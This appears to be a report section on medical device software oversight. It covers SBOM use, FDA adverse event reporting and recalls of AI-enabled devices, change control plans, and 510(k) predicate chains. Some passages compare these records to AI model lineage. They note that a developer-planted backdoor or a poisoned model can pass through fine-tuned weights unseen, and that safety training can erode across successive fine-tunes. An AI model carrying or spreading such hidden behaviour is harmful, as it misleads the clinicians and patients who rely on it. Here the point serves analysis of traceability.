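Critics say that companies produce SBOMs to satisfy a rule and that hardly anyone reads them. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) has the best numbers supporting them. It used interviews with 61 practitioners at nine software companies in the US and Europe to score each company's adoption of 73 security tasks from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully in place), in steps of 0.25. Delivering SBOMs averaged 0.19. Using the SBOMs that came with other people's software averaged 0.03, joint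 lowest of all the tasks, which means that one company had begun to look into it and the other eight had done nothing.

These companies had made supply chain security a priority, so ordinary firms were probably no further ahead. Williams and Migues suggest that the interviewees may still have regarded SBOMs as compliance "checkboxes". However, the interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when the US requirements were new, and the companies made software, so the interviews provide little evidence about what a hospital does in 2026.

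Later evidence is weaker. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), an account of a meeting on government supply chain security, repeats the complaint from earlier industry meetings that SBOMs have become "mere checkmarks" and that companies supply the minimum. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) similarly argues that end users receive SBOMs but don't know what to do with them. It also claims, based on conversations at meetings, that developers use SBOMs extensively, but concedes that nobody can know this without a way to report use. According to *Software Dark Matter* (2026), a producer can plausibly blame a missing component on the limits of its SBOM generator.

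Survey results are more favourable, mostly because of who was surveyed and what they were asked. In *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), 20 of the 31 SBOM users who answered a question about frequency of use said they used SBOMs at least weekly, but that group excluded people who never opened one. A Linux Foundation survey cited by Wang and colleagues found that 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning SBOM strategies, but that figure combines the two groups.

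The security vendor RunSafe commissioned the most relevant survey for devices in 2026. TechTarget reports that nearly 81% of respondents called an SBOM important or essential when evaluating a device, and 35% would not consider a device without one. The 551 respondents had a say in buying devices for hospitals in the US, the UK and Germany, according to HealthExec's *Race tightens between cybersecurity pros in healthcare and cyber bad guys everywhere*. RunSafe has an interest in the subject, and the questions concern buying devices, not using SBOMs.

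Defenders of SBOMs reply that people will use them once the tools are good enough. Participants at the 2025 summit said that no SBOM tools existed in 2021, but that by 2025 tools could, with some effort, nearly produce good lists. They also said that an SBOM is only data and usually describes one component, while a hospital or agency needs to see across whole systems. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023), based on 17 interviews and 65 survey responses, had already found little adoption. Williams and Migues cite it on the need for better tools to read SBOMs.

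It is plausible that hospitals have made little use of these lists because they lacked tools to process them. A person can't usefully read a list of several thousand components, and the hospitals in the 2019 pilot couldn't load the files into their asset databases without modifying them. If this explanation is right, use should be rising among hospitals that have bought such tools. Nobody has yet measured whether it is, so the critics' evidence about past use is better than any available evidence about current use.

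### URGENT/11 and Log4Shell

SBOMs should be most useful when a flaw turns up in a widely used component and nobody knows which devices contain it. This happened with URGENT/11, a set of 11 flaws in IPnet that the security firm Armis disclosed in July 2019. IPnet is networking code used in VxWorks, an operating system for embedded devices. That October, FDA warned that several other operating systems might also contain IPnet. Its original developer had licensed it to others before Wind River, the company behind VxWorks, bought that developer. By October, manufacturers had identified affected devices including an infusion pump, an imaging system and an anaesthesia machine.

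A hospital that knew its pump ran VxWorks could ask about a patch, but one whose pump ran one of the other systems had no obvious reason to ask. An SBOM would have helped only if it listed components inside the operating system, a level of detail the minimum elements have called for only since 2026. The device maker might not have been able to produce the entry for IPnet by itself, because IPnet came inside the operating system rather than from a package manager, and the results of Reichmann and colleagues suggest that SBOM generators are poor at finding such components. The maker would have needed an accurate list from its operating system supplier.

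SBOMs were better suited to Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs. If an attacker got a program to log specially written text, perhaps by typing it into a login box, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Log4j has a well-known name, clear version numbers and an entry in Java's main package collection, so a search of good SBOMs should have found many of the affected products. Developers also found related flaws and had to issue further fixes within weeks, and a stored SBOM makes it easy to repeat the search.

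Log4j was hard to find because it was often nested inside other files. Java developers often pack a program and all its libraries into one file, and a product may contain several such files from different suppliers. In tests by Reichmann and colleagues, two of the five generators found a library packed this way. Results from Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest the same weakness, with Microsoft's generator finding 98.4% of Java components on average and Syft finding 36.9%. Depending on the tool, the absence of Log4j from a list could therefore be strong evidence that a product didn't contain it, or almost no evidence.

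Reichmann and colleagues recount that a patch was available after 16 days, but that the US Cyber Safety Review Board warned the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer". Both incidents happened before the SBOM requirement for devices took effect. They are good evidence that a record of components is needed, but not that such records worked.

### The Contec CMS8000

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. On 30 January 2025, CISA and FDA warned that its software contained a backdoor. The monitor tried to connect to a fixed internet address that belonged to a university rather than the manufacturer. It could download files from that address, overwrite its own software, and send patient data to the address. FDA said it knew of no injuries or deaths.

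The security firm Claroty later disputed the word "backdoor", arguing that the address appeared in the product's manuals and that bad design was more likely than malice. On either account, the fault was in how the manufacturer's own software behaved. A complete and accurate SBOM for the monitor could have listed an ordinary operating system and utilities, none with a relevant published flaw, and a hospital searching it would have found nothing wrong. CISA found the problem by examining the software, and a hospital might have noticed it by watching the monitor's network traffic.

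The same limit would apply to an AI model whose own developer had planted a backdoor, since an accurate record of its parent models and datasets would not reveal it. Records could still help after someone had found the backdoor. Resellers sold the Contec monitor under other names, including the Epsimed MN-120, so a hospital that searched its inventory for "Contec" could miss some of its affected monitors. To find them all, it needed a record of which products were relabelled Contec monitors.

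### Whether SBOMs speed up response

CISA states that organisations that check SBOMs for a newly discovered flaw respond significantly faster than those without SBOMs, but it gives no figures. The generator studies measured lists and alerts, and the interview studies measured adoption, but none measured response time. Hospitals in the 2019 pilot found flawed components quickly, but no hospitals ran the same search without SBOMs for comparison.

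Comparing hospitals that collect SBOMs with hospitals that don't would probably overstate the benefit of SBOMs, because a hospital that demands them is also likely to have more security staff and a better inventory of its devices. Comparing devices within one hospital would remove that difference. After the next vulnerability like Log4Shell, the hospital could record how long it took to establish whether each device was affected, and compare devices with and without an SBOM. But the devices with SBOMs would mostly be newer, with makers that still respond to enquiries. Comparing devices authorised shortly before and shortly after 29 March 2023, when the SBOM requirement took effect, would reduce this problem, although some makers were already supplying SBOMs voluntarily.

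A drill would give a cleaner answer. Researchers could give several hospital teams the same advisory and the same set of devices, then provide SBOMs to a randomly chosen half of the teams. The other teams would call manufacturers, search old documents and scan the network, as hospitals do now.

Such a drill should time the search for affected devices separately from the patching, because an SBOM can shorten only the search. After Log4Shell, much of the delay came after the patch was ready, and an SBOM doesn't make it easier to install a patch or take a ventilator out of use for an afternoon. The researchers would also need to know beforehand which devices were affected, so that they could count the ones each team missed. Otherwise a team with an incomplete SBOM might score well for finishing early even though it had missed devices.

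## What adverse event reports and recalls reveal about device surveillance

Unlike SBOMs, adverse event reports start with a death, an injury or a fault in a device already in use, and someone then has to work back to the cause. Postmarket surveillance is the collection and study of such evidence after a product goes on sale. In the United States, it has long centred on the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE), the FDA's public database of adverse event reports on medical devices.

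### How a report reaches the database

FDA published its core reporting regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, in December 1995. It sets different duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", a term that covers hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the event calls for urgent action |
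| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | The manufacturer | 30 days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Clinicians and patients | Anything they choose | FDA or the manufacturer | None |

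The manufacturer's 30 days begin when it learns of the event. Deadlines are shorter in the European Union, where, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, manufacturers have 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 15 for other serious incidents.

Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS. In a typical case, a nurse notices that an infusion pump ran too fast and tells the hospital's equipment staff, who complain to the maker. The maker decides whether the event counts as reportable, picks codes for the type of problem and files the report. The process can stop at any of these steps, leaving the event out of MAUDE. If the pump hurt nobody, the hospital has no duty to report the event, so the maker may never hear of it.

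The report form has a field for the unique device identifier (UDI), a code on the device's label. The code combines a device identifier, which stands for the maker and model, with a production identifier, which gives details such as the lot or serial number. For software that users download, FDA's labelling rules put the version number in the production identifier. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021) describes the public UDI database. Companies submit a record for each device identifier, with a description, the manufacturer, the risk class and a three-letter product code for the type of device. The database doesn't hold production identifiers, so the lot or version involved in a particular event has to come from the event report.

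A UDI is meant to do for a device what a common identifier does for a component in an SBOM, but researchers often match records in other ways. Ceross and Bergmann linked the two databases by product code, which identifies a type of device rather than a specific product. Others search MAUDE by device and manufacturer name, which brings back the naming problem hospitals had in the SBOM pilot.

### Summary reports outside the public database

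For about two decades, many reports never reached MAUDE. The regulation lets FDA grant exemptions and approve alternative ways of reporting, and in 2000 the agency used this power to launch alternative summary reporting, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Obscure FDA device reporting exemptions draw patient and provider concern*. Manufacturers in the programme sent FDA a quarterly spreadsheet instead of a report on each event.

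KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. More than a million reports, spanning about 15 years, were held in a database that only FDA could search. An FDA spokeswoman defended the programme, saying it made reviewing events more efficient without sacrificing quality. That argument is reasonable for an agency that already understands a device's common faults, but a surgeon choosing between two devices would search MAUDE, find few reports and have no way of knowing that the rest were elsewhere.

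FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017, as it developed a replacement that required a public summary report, and it ended the programme in 2019. However, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in *The BMJ* which found that FDA had continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. Of the summary reports in the study, 57% described an event with no identified device or use problem, and 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. The study also found that 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

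A row in the database can cover more than one event, so a researcher who counts rows will undercount events for companies that file summaries. AI developers might ask for a similar concession, such as filing totals instead of a record for each model or dataset. This would save work but remove the details needed to trace a fault.

### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% arrived 31 to 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived later. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

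BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million. That figure seems to include reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. The percentages imply that about 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, about 400,000 of them by more than six months. The smaller figure is still serious. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the problem may lie more with a few companies' complaint handling than with the deadline itself. Everhart and colleagues recommend more active enforcement by FDA.

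A six-month delay in reporting an adverse event is a bigger problem for software than for a hip implant, because the implant's design will probably be the same when the report arrives, but the software may have been updated several times.

### The new database of 2026

FDA changed the database in 2026 but not the reporting duties. On 11 March it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that device data were due to move there by the end of May, and that FDA announced on 11 May that electronic reports could no longer use certain country codes and adverse event codes. Chen's *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026), a guide for manufacturers from early June, lists MAUDE among six databases that AEMS replaced, but FDA says it is still implementing the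 consolidation, including for devices.

The new system may make reports easier to use. For drugs, it publishes reports in close to real time and charts the data. Morgan Lewis expects similar functions for devices, with events going back to 1986, compared with about ten years in MAUDE. But the new system can't restore a date or software version that the manufacturer left out. The studies that follow all used MAUDE, but the move is unlikely to make their findings obsolete because those findings mostly concern what people reported.

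### What the reports on software and AI contain

Ceross and Bergmann found that 215 of the 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000, were on products that consisted only of software. These products made up 515 of 2,628,409 registered devices, or about one in 5,100, so their share of reports was about a fifth of their share of registrations.

This doesn't mean software is five times safer, because registrations don't measure how often devices are used, and a catheter sold in ten sizes may have ten device identifiers while a program has one. The researchers identified software by searching for product codes with "software" in the name, so they missed programs filed under other codes. They noted that reports were rising faster than registrations, and suggested that companies might be selling software too early or that reporting might have improved.

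Babic and colleagues compiled 823 AI-enabled devices and the 943 reports linked to them. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with its own table, where the four most common product types account for 82%. Most MAUDE reports about "AI devices" therefore concern a few products, and many of the faults are traditional ones, such as a wrong glucose reading.

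The reports on AI devices were less complete than those on devices in general. The event date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 21.9% of reports overall, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. The location was missing from every AI report, but it was also missing from 90.1% of reports overall, so that gap is mostly not specific to AI.

MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Of the 943 reports, 91% were of malfunctions and two were of deaths. In both deaths, the person who filed the report gave no indication that the glucose monitor was involved. In another case, a heart analysis service returned a false negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company reported the event as an injury, then traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

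Babic and colleagues regard "injury" as the wrong label for that last case. This seems too strict, because the regulation counts user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, and the label records what happened to the patient. Their underlying complaint is still fair, because the label doesn't distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the surrounding equipment or a person's mistake. A researcher who wants to know the cause has to read each account.

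*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm, 9% effects on the delivery of care and 4% near misses. According to Babic and colleagues, the analysis covered 2015 to 2021 and found that user errors and the way people applied the devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm.

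Finding adverse event reports that involve AI takes a lot of work. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* says that device naming systems have no code for AI, so the researchers had to screen reports by hand. They tried language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

The number of reports on a device depends on at least four things:

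reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported

MAUDE gives only the left-hand side. Suppose two programs look for nodules on CT scans, and the product of the last two factors is 1% for program A and 50% for program B.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Scans read | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 scans | 2 | 10 |
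| Share of failures noticed and reported | 1% | 50% |
| Failures | 4,000 | 20 |
| Failures per 100,000 scans | 200 | 20 |

A researcher using MAUDE sees only the number of reports, shown in the first row. A looks four times worse than B on that measure, but five times better in reports per scan. After also adjusting for the share of failures that were noticed and reported, A turns out to be ten times worse.

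Nobody has good estimates of the missing shares for AI devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. Both figures count people rather than events, and they come from overlapping but different sets of surveys whose results varied widely. They suggest that many events go unreported, but we can't use them to fill in the table.

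Babic and colleagues give examples of how the number of reports may overstate or understate a device's risk. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, but many described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. Its maker may also have been unusually diligent about reporting. A remote patient monitoring platform had only two reports, both of which described a failure to send an emergency alert to the right person. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the platform might well be more dangerous than the glucose monitor.

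### Wrong outputs without a malfunction

People probably notice an especially small share of AI failures. An infusion pump sounds an alarm when it stops, but a nodule detector that misses a nodule returns the same clean result it would for a healthy patient. Even with that miss, the detector may be performing as well as its maker told FDA it would. If a doctor finds the cancer a year later, perhaps at another hospital, they may have no reason to suspect the software.

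Probabilistic outputs make this worse. Babic and colleagues ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease. Nobody can tell from that one case, because the device also gave the patient a 20% chance of being healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. The reporting system can miss this kind of fault because it collects individual cases, and the fault is visible only across a group of patients.

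Ordinary software faults are often easier to identify than faulty predictions. In November 2026, FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026) announced a correction to a breathing device that could display incorrect therapy pressure statistics because of a data-handling fault. Like the nodule detector, the device could keep running with a fault. But an engineer can calculate the correct pressure statistic, while a prediction about one patient often can't be checked until much later.

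Clinicians are not a reliable check either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them image-based explanations of the advice didn't significantly protect them. Clinicians who believe wrong advice will not report it. Those who see that it is useless may stop looking at it, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody would think to report that either.

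Studies that actively look for errors find ones that individual reports miss. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, also described by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers checked a language model's advice in 1,469 patient visits and judged it actively harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those, the advice appeared in the final notes. Because the reviewers knew how many visits they had examined, they could calculate a rate, though it measures bad advice and not injury. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events deemed related to the system. A database that collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions could easily have received nothing about any of the 115 visits.

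### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the maker has normally investigated and decided to act. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI-enabled devices authorised up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 (4.8%), half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The researchers looked for earlier evidence of problems in MAUDE and in field safety notices (manufacturers' announcements of corrective action) from 18 European countries.

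| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Had a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Had no such study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| In MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| In European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| In both | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |
| In neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

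The paper emphasises clinical evidence, and the raw difference in recalls is large, but it shrinks after adjustment for other features of the devices. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rate of recall over time in two groups, was 1.39 for devices with missing information, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are consistent with either no increase in risk or a considerable one.

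The difference between software alone and software combined with hardware is much better supported, with a ratio of 4.45 and an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. Combined products have more parts that can break. People may also notice a broken part more readily than a wrong prediction, in which case the low rate for software partly reflects faults that nobody found. The recall data can't separate these explanations.

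Ren and colleagues also report that problems with how people used the devices "most often triggered recalls", but their method doesn't show that these problems caused the recalls. They recorded whether any report or notice for a device had ever mentioned a given type of problem and whether the device had been recalled, but not the reason for each recall. Twelve of the 31 devices with a reported use problem had been recalled, as had nine of the 18 whose reports included the code for insufficient information. The link between recalls and European notices is also partly circular, because a European notice of corrective action may concern the same fault as the American recall.

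The last row of the table shows that 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. Some makers may have found the fault through their own testing. Reports on other devices may exist under names that the search didn't match. Either way, the researchers found nothing in the two sources that would have warned an outsider about these 22 devices.

### What spontaneous reports are good for

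In MAUDE's defense, it was meant to flag problems that need investigation, not to measure rates. It relies on spontaneous reports, which depend on someone noticing a problem and passing it on, and one detailed report may be enough to flag a problem. An engineer would want to read both reports about missed emergency alerts, even though they don't show how often the platform fails.

*Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020) describes a review of FDA's safety communications. The review found that the agency relied mainly on direct reports and on surveillance initiated by regulators. The researchers thought this reliance could delay the detection of problems, and wanted FDA to search for them more actively.

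Checks before sale can't replace reports from the field. According to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved during one decade later had serious recalls, and no consistent characteristics distinguished the recalled devices. MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, can include faults that nobody thought to test for. But people can't report a fault they don't notice, and they are likely to miss one when an AI model gets worse slowly.

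### Attributing harm to a software version

Detecting a problem with a product is easier than establishing which version of its software caused it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software version updates, and they add that updates and adverse events are incompletely linked. For a large share of these devices, the product's name alone therefore doesn't identify the software version.

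Suppose the maker of a nodule detector replaces version 3.0 with version 3.1 on 1 June. On 5 July, the maker reports a missed nodule without giving the date of the scan, so either version could have read it. With the date, an investigator could make a good guess, but some hospitals may have installed the update weeks late. The investigator can be certain only if the hospital's system stored the version number with each result, or if the reporter copied the full UDI from the screen at the time.

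Identifying the version still doesn't prove that the update caused the harm. If version 3.0 had six reports from 300,000 scans and version 3.1 had six from 50,000, the reporting rate rose from 2 to 12 per 100,000 scans. That increase is worth investigating, although publicity about the update could have contributed to it by making doctors more alert to errors. The best test is to run the same scan through both versions. Software has this advantage over a broken implant, but only if the maker kept the old version, with its model weights and settings, and the hospital kept the scan.

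Babic and colleagues propose changes that would address some of these problems. Manufacturers would report each quarter whether they have significantly updated the training data or substantially changed the conditions in which a device is used. They would also test whether similar patients get similar results and check how the device performs across different patient groups. An independent investigation would precede any report of a serious injury or death. Such investigations could improve the reports, but they would be hard to complete within the 30 days allowed for reporting, a deadline many reports already miss.

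They also discuss labels, like those on food, that describe the people on whom a maker trained and tested a device. A hospital in California could then see that a device had been tested only on middle-aged men in New York. But a label can't show that performance has since declined. Sebin and Karaman Sebin would have hospitals and developers monitor for such declines directly, by counting harm and near misses per use and rechecking performance after each change of model, data or version.

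Monitoring of this kind would supply the count of uses that MAUDE lacks. It would cost more than waiting for complaints, and small hospitals would probably have to pool their data because they may not see enough cases to detect a modest decline. Pooling by version would require storing the version number with every result. The quarterly reports would require this too, because a record that the training data changed in March is of little use for explaining an injury in May if nobody knows which version the patient's hospital was running.

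## How device regulators track modified and derived products

When a maker replaces version 3.0 of its nodule detector with version 3.1, it may send FDA a full new submission or nothing. For devices cleared through the 510(k) route, the maker decides which by applying a rule and a set of questions that FDA wrote. An investigator who wants to know what changed between the versions may therefore find a public file or have to ask the maker.

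### When a software change needs a new 510(k)

Under 21 CFR 807.81, a maker must file a new 510(k) submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. An improvement can count as a significant effect, so a maker can't skip the submission just because the new version performs better. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, FDA broke the rule into questions.

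| Question about the change | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? | No new 510(k) |
| Does it only return the device to the specifications of the last cleared version? | No new 510(k) |
| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not effectively control? | New 510(k) |
| Does it require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? | New 510(k) |
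| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) |

If the answers to these questions indicate that no new 510(k) is needed, the maker normally keeps a written record of its reasoning on file. An FDA inspector can ask for that record, but a hospital can't look it up.

A device maker has to compare each new version with the one FDA last cleared, even if it has sold several versions since. If a detector has had four small updates that needed no submission, the maker has to judge the fifth together with the other four. This stops makers from splitting a large change into small updates that each look harmless.

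Suppose the nodule detector is an image classifier that marks each suspicious spot on a CT scan as a nodule or as harmless. Its maker wants to retrain it on scans from newer machines without changing the program or its intended use. The change neither fixes a security problem nor restores an earlier specification. A missed nodule can delay a cancer diagnosis, and the retrained model may miss different nodules from the old one. Sensitivity, the share of real nodules the detector finds, is also a performance specification tied directly to the detector's intended use. The maker would probably need a new 510(k) for this retraining and another for the next.

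### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker ask once for a series of such changes. FDA authorised the first PCCPs in 2020, before Congress had provided for them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law that created the SBOM duty in December 2022 also added section 515C, which lets a maker carry out changes that follow an authorised plan without a new submission. FDA's guidance on plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts.

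| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the nodule detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retraining on scans from newer machines, with the same architecture and intended use |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release each update, with pass marks set beforehand | A reserved test set of 1,000 nodules, a minimum sensitivity of 90%, no more than a 5-point fall for any type of nodule, and no increase in false alarms |
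| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | The model may fit the new machines at the expense of older ones or of rarer nodules, so the protocol tests each group separately |

The maker now retrains the model twice. Neither candidate raises more false alarms than version 3.0.

| | Version 3.0 | Candidate A | Candidate B |
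|---|---|---|---|
| Solid nodules found, of 900 | 828 (92%) | 864 (96%) | 855 (95%) |
| Faint "ground-glass" nodules found, of 100 | 72 (72%) | 60 (60%) | 75 (75%) |
| All nodules found, of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 924 (92.4%) | 930 (93%) |

Candidate A finds more nodules overall, but its sensitivity to ground-glass nodules fell by 12 points, so it fails and the maker can't release it under the plan. Candidate B passes and can go on sale without a new 510(k). The plan doesn't cover using the detector on children, so the ordinary rule applies again if the maker later wants to do that.

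The test set has only 100 ground-glass nodules, so chance could account for a good part of the 12-point fall. A maker that keeps retraining until a candidate passes will also eventually pass by luck, unless it brings in new test cases.

Such a plan also assumes that changes come in separate versions. This has held so far. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning while in use, according to the Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet.

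A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) goes partway towards making a device's changes traceable. The maker has to record the data, tests and result for each update, which is close to what a model lineage record would contain. FDA's guidance recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and that labelling tell users about updates, but the detailed record of each retraining stays with the maker.

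### How often makers update AI devices

Public records show very little retraining. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed updates to FDA-authorised AI devices and found reports of retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of the devices, and of new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a much higher share of radiology devices with software version updates, but those updates can range from a new menu to a new model.

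The true rate of retraining could be higher than 2%, because a maker would have left no public record if it decided that no 510(k) was necessary, or if it retrained under a PCCP and told only its customers. Retraining may still be uncommon, since each new submission costs money.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of retraining on models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. AUC fell by as much as 0.18 when a model moved to a new hospital. Retraining on that hospital's images raised AUC there by up to 0.23 but significantly worsened performance at the original hospital. One response would be to give each hospital its own version, but then a record of a single current version would no longer identify the model that analyzed a patient's scan.

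The public files contain little information about the models. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale for how much their public summaries disclosed about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3, and more than half the devices had summaries with no performance figure. A researcher can often use these files to establish that a device changed, but seldom to establish what data the maker used to change it.

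### Predicate chains as a lineage record

The same files show much more clearly which earlier device a maker compared its own with. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them cleared through the 510(k) route. This route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. The new device's technology must be the same or raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the predicate usually had a predicate too, researchers can follow the citations back for decades.

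The best-known case is a metal-on-metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, which its maker recalled in 2010. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg used the citations on file to trace the implant's claims of equivalence through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of those earlier devices were metal-on-metal hips that had fallen out of use because too many patients needed repeat surgery.

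Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) did the same for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third of these devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, so a program that flags disease might descend from one that measures a structure in an image. The researchers considered this a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

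A recalled device can remain a valid predicate. The law excludes devices that FDA itself removed from the market or that a court found misbranded or adulterated, but nearly all recalls are voluntary. In 2023 draft guidance, FDA recommended avoiding predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) Pathway and Risk of Subsequent Recalls*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates and descendants of 156 devices of all kinds that had Class I recalls, the most serious grade, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 (48.1%) had at least one descendant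 with a Class I recall.

Compared with matched controls, devices cleared on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the association doesn't show that the new devices inherited their predicates' faults. Ventilators and infusion pumps can kill when they fail, so they and their predicates are more likely than thermometers to have Class I recalls. A maker with poor quality control may also cite its own earlier product as the predicate. A recalled predicate still looks like a useful warning for someone deciding which devices to inspect first, since the cause matters less for that decision.

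There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI devices, and with so few recalls tied to AI components, one would be very imprecise.

### How far predicates resemble parent models

Small changes can accumulate across both predicate chains and fine-tuning lineages. Suppose FDA accepts a new detector as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than 2 points below its predicate's. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% even though every comparison was acceptable. Similarly, a model that several developers fine-tune in turn can gradually lose its safety training if each developer tests only against the previous version. In both cases, an investigator needs to see the whole chain because the last step may look harmless on its own.

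A predicate is an existing device that the applicant chooses for comparison, often a competitor's product. Two nodule detectors can be substantially equivalent without sharing any code or training images. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, can inherit a backdoor through its parent's weights.

| | Predicate link | Fine-tuning link |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | The new device is comparable to an earlier one | The new model's weights came from an earlier model |
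| What passes along it | Possibly design ideas, and a standard of evidence | Weights, with any hidden behaviour in them |
| How a checker could test it | Compare intended use, technology and performance | Compare weights or behaviour, or inspect training records |
| What a missing link means | FDA can't clear the device through this route | The model still works, and nobody may notice |

Searching predicate chains for a poisoned model would therefore return devices that cite an affected product but contain a different model. It would also miss devices that contain the poisoned model but cite an unrelated predicate.

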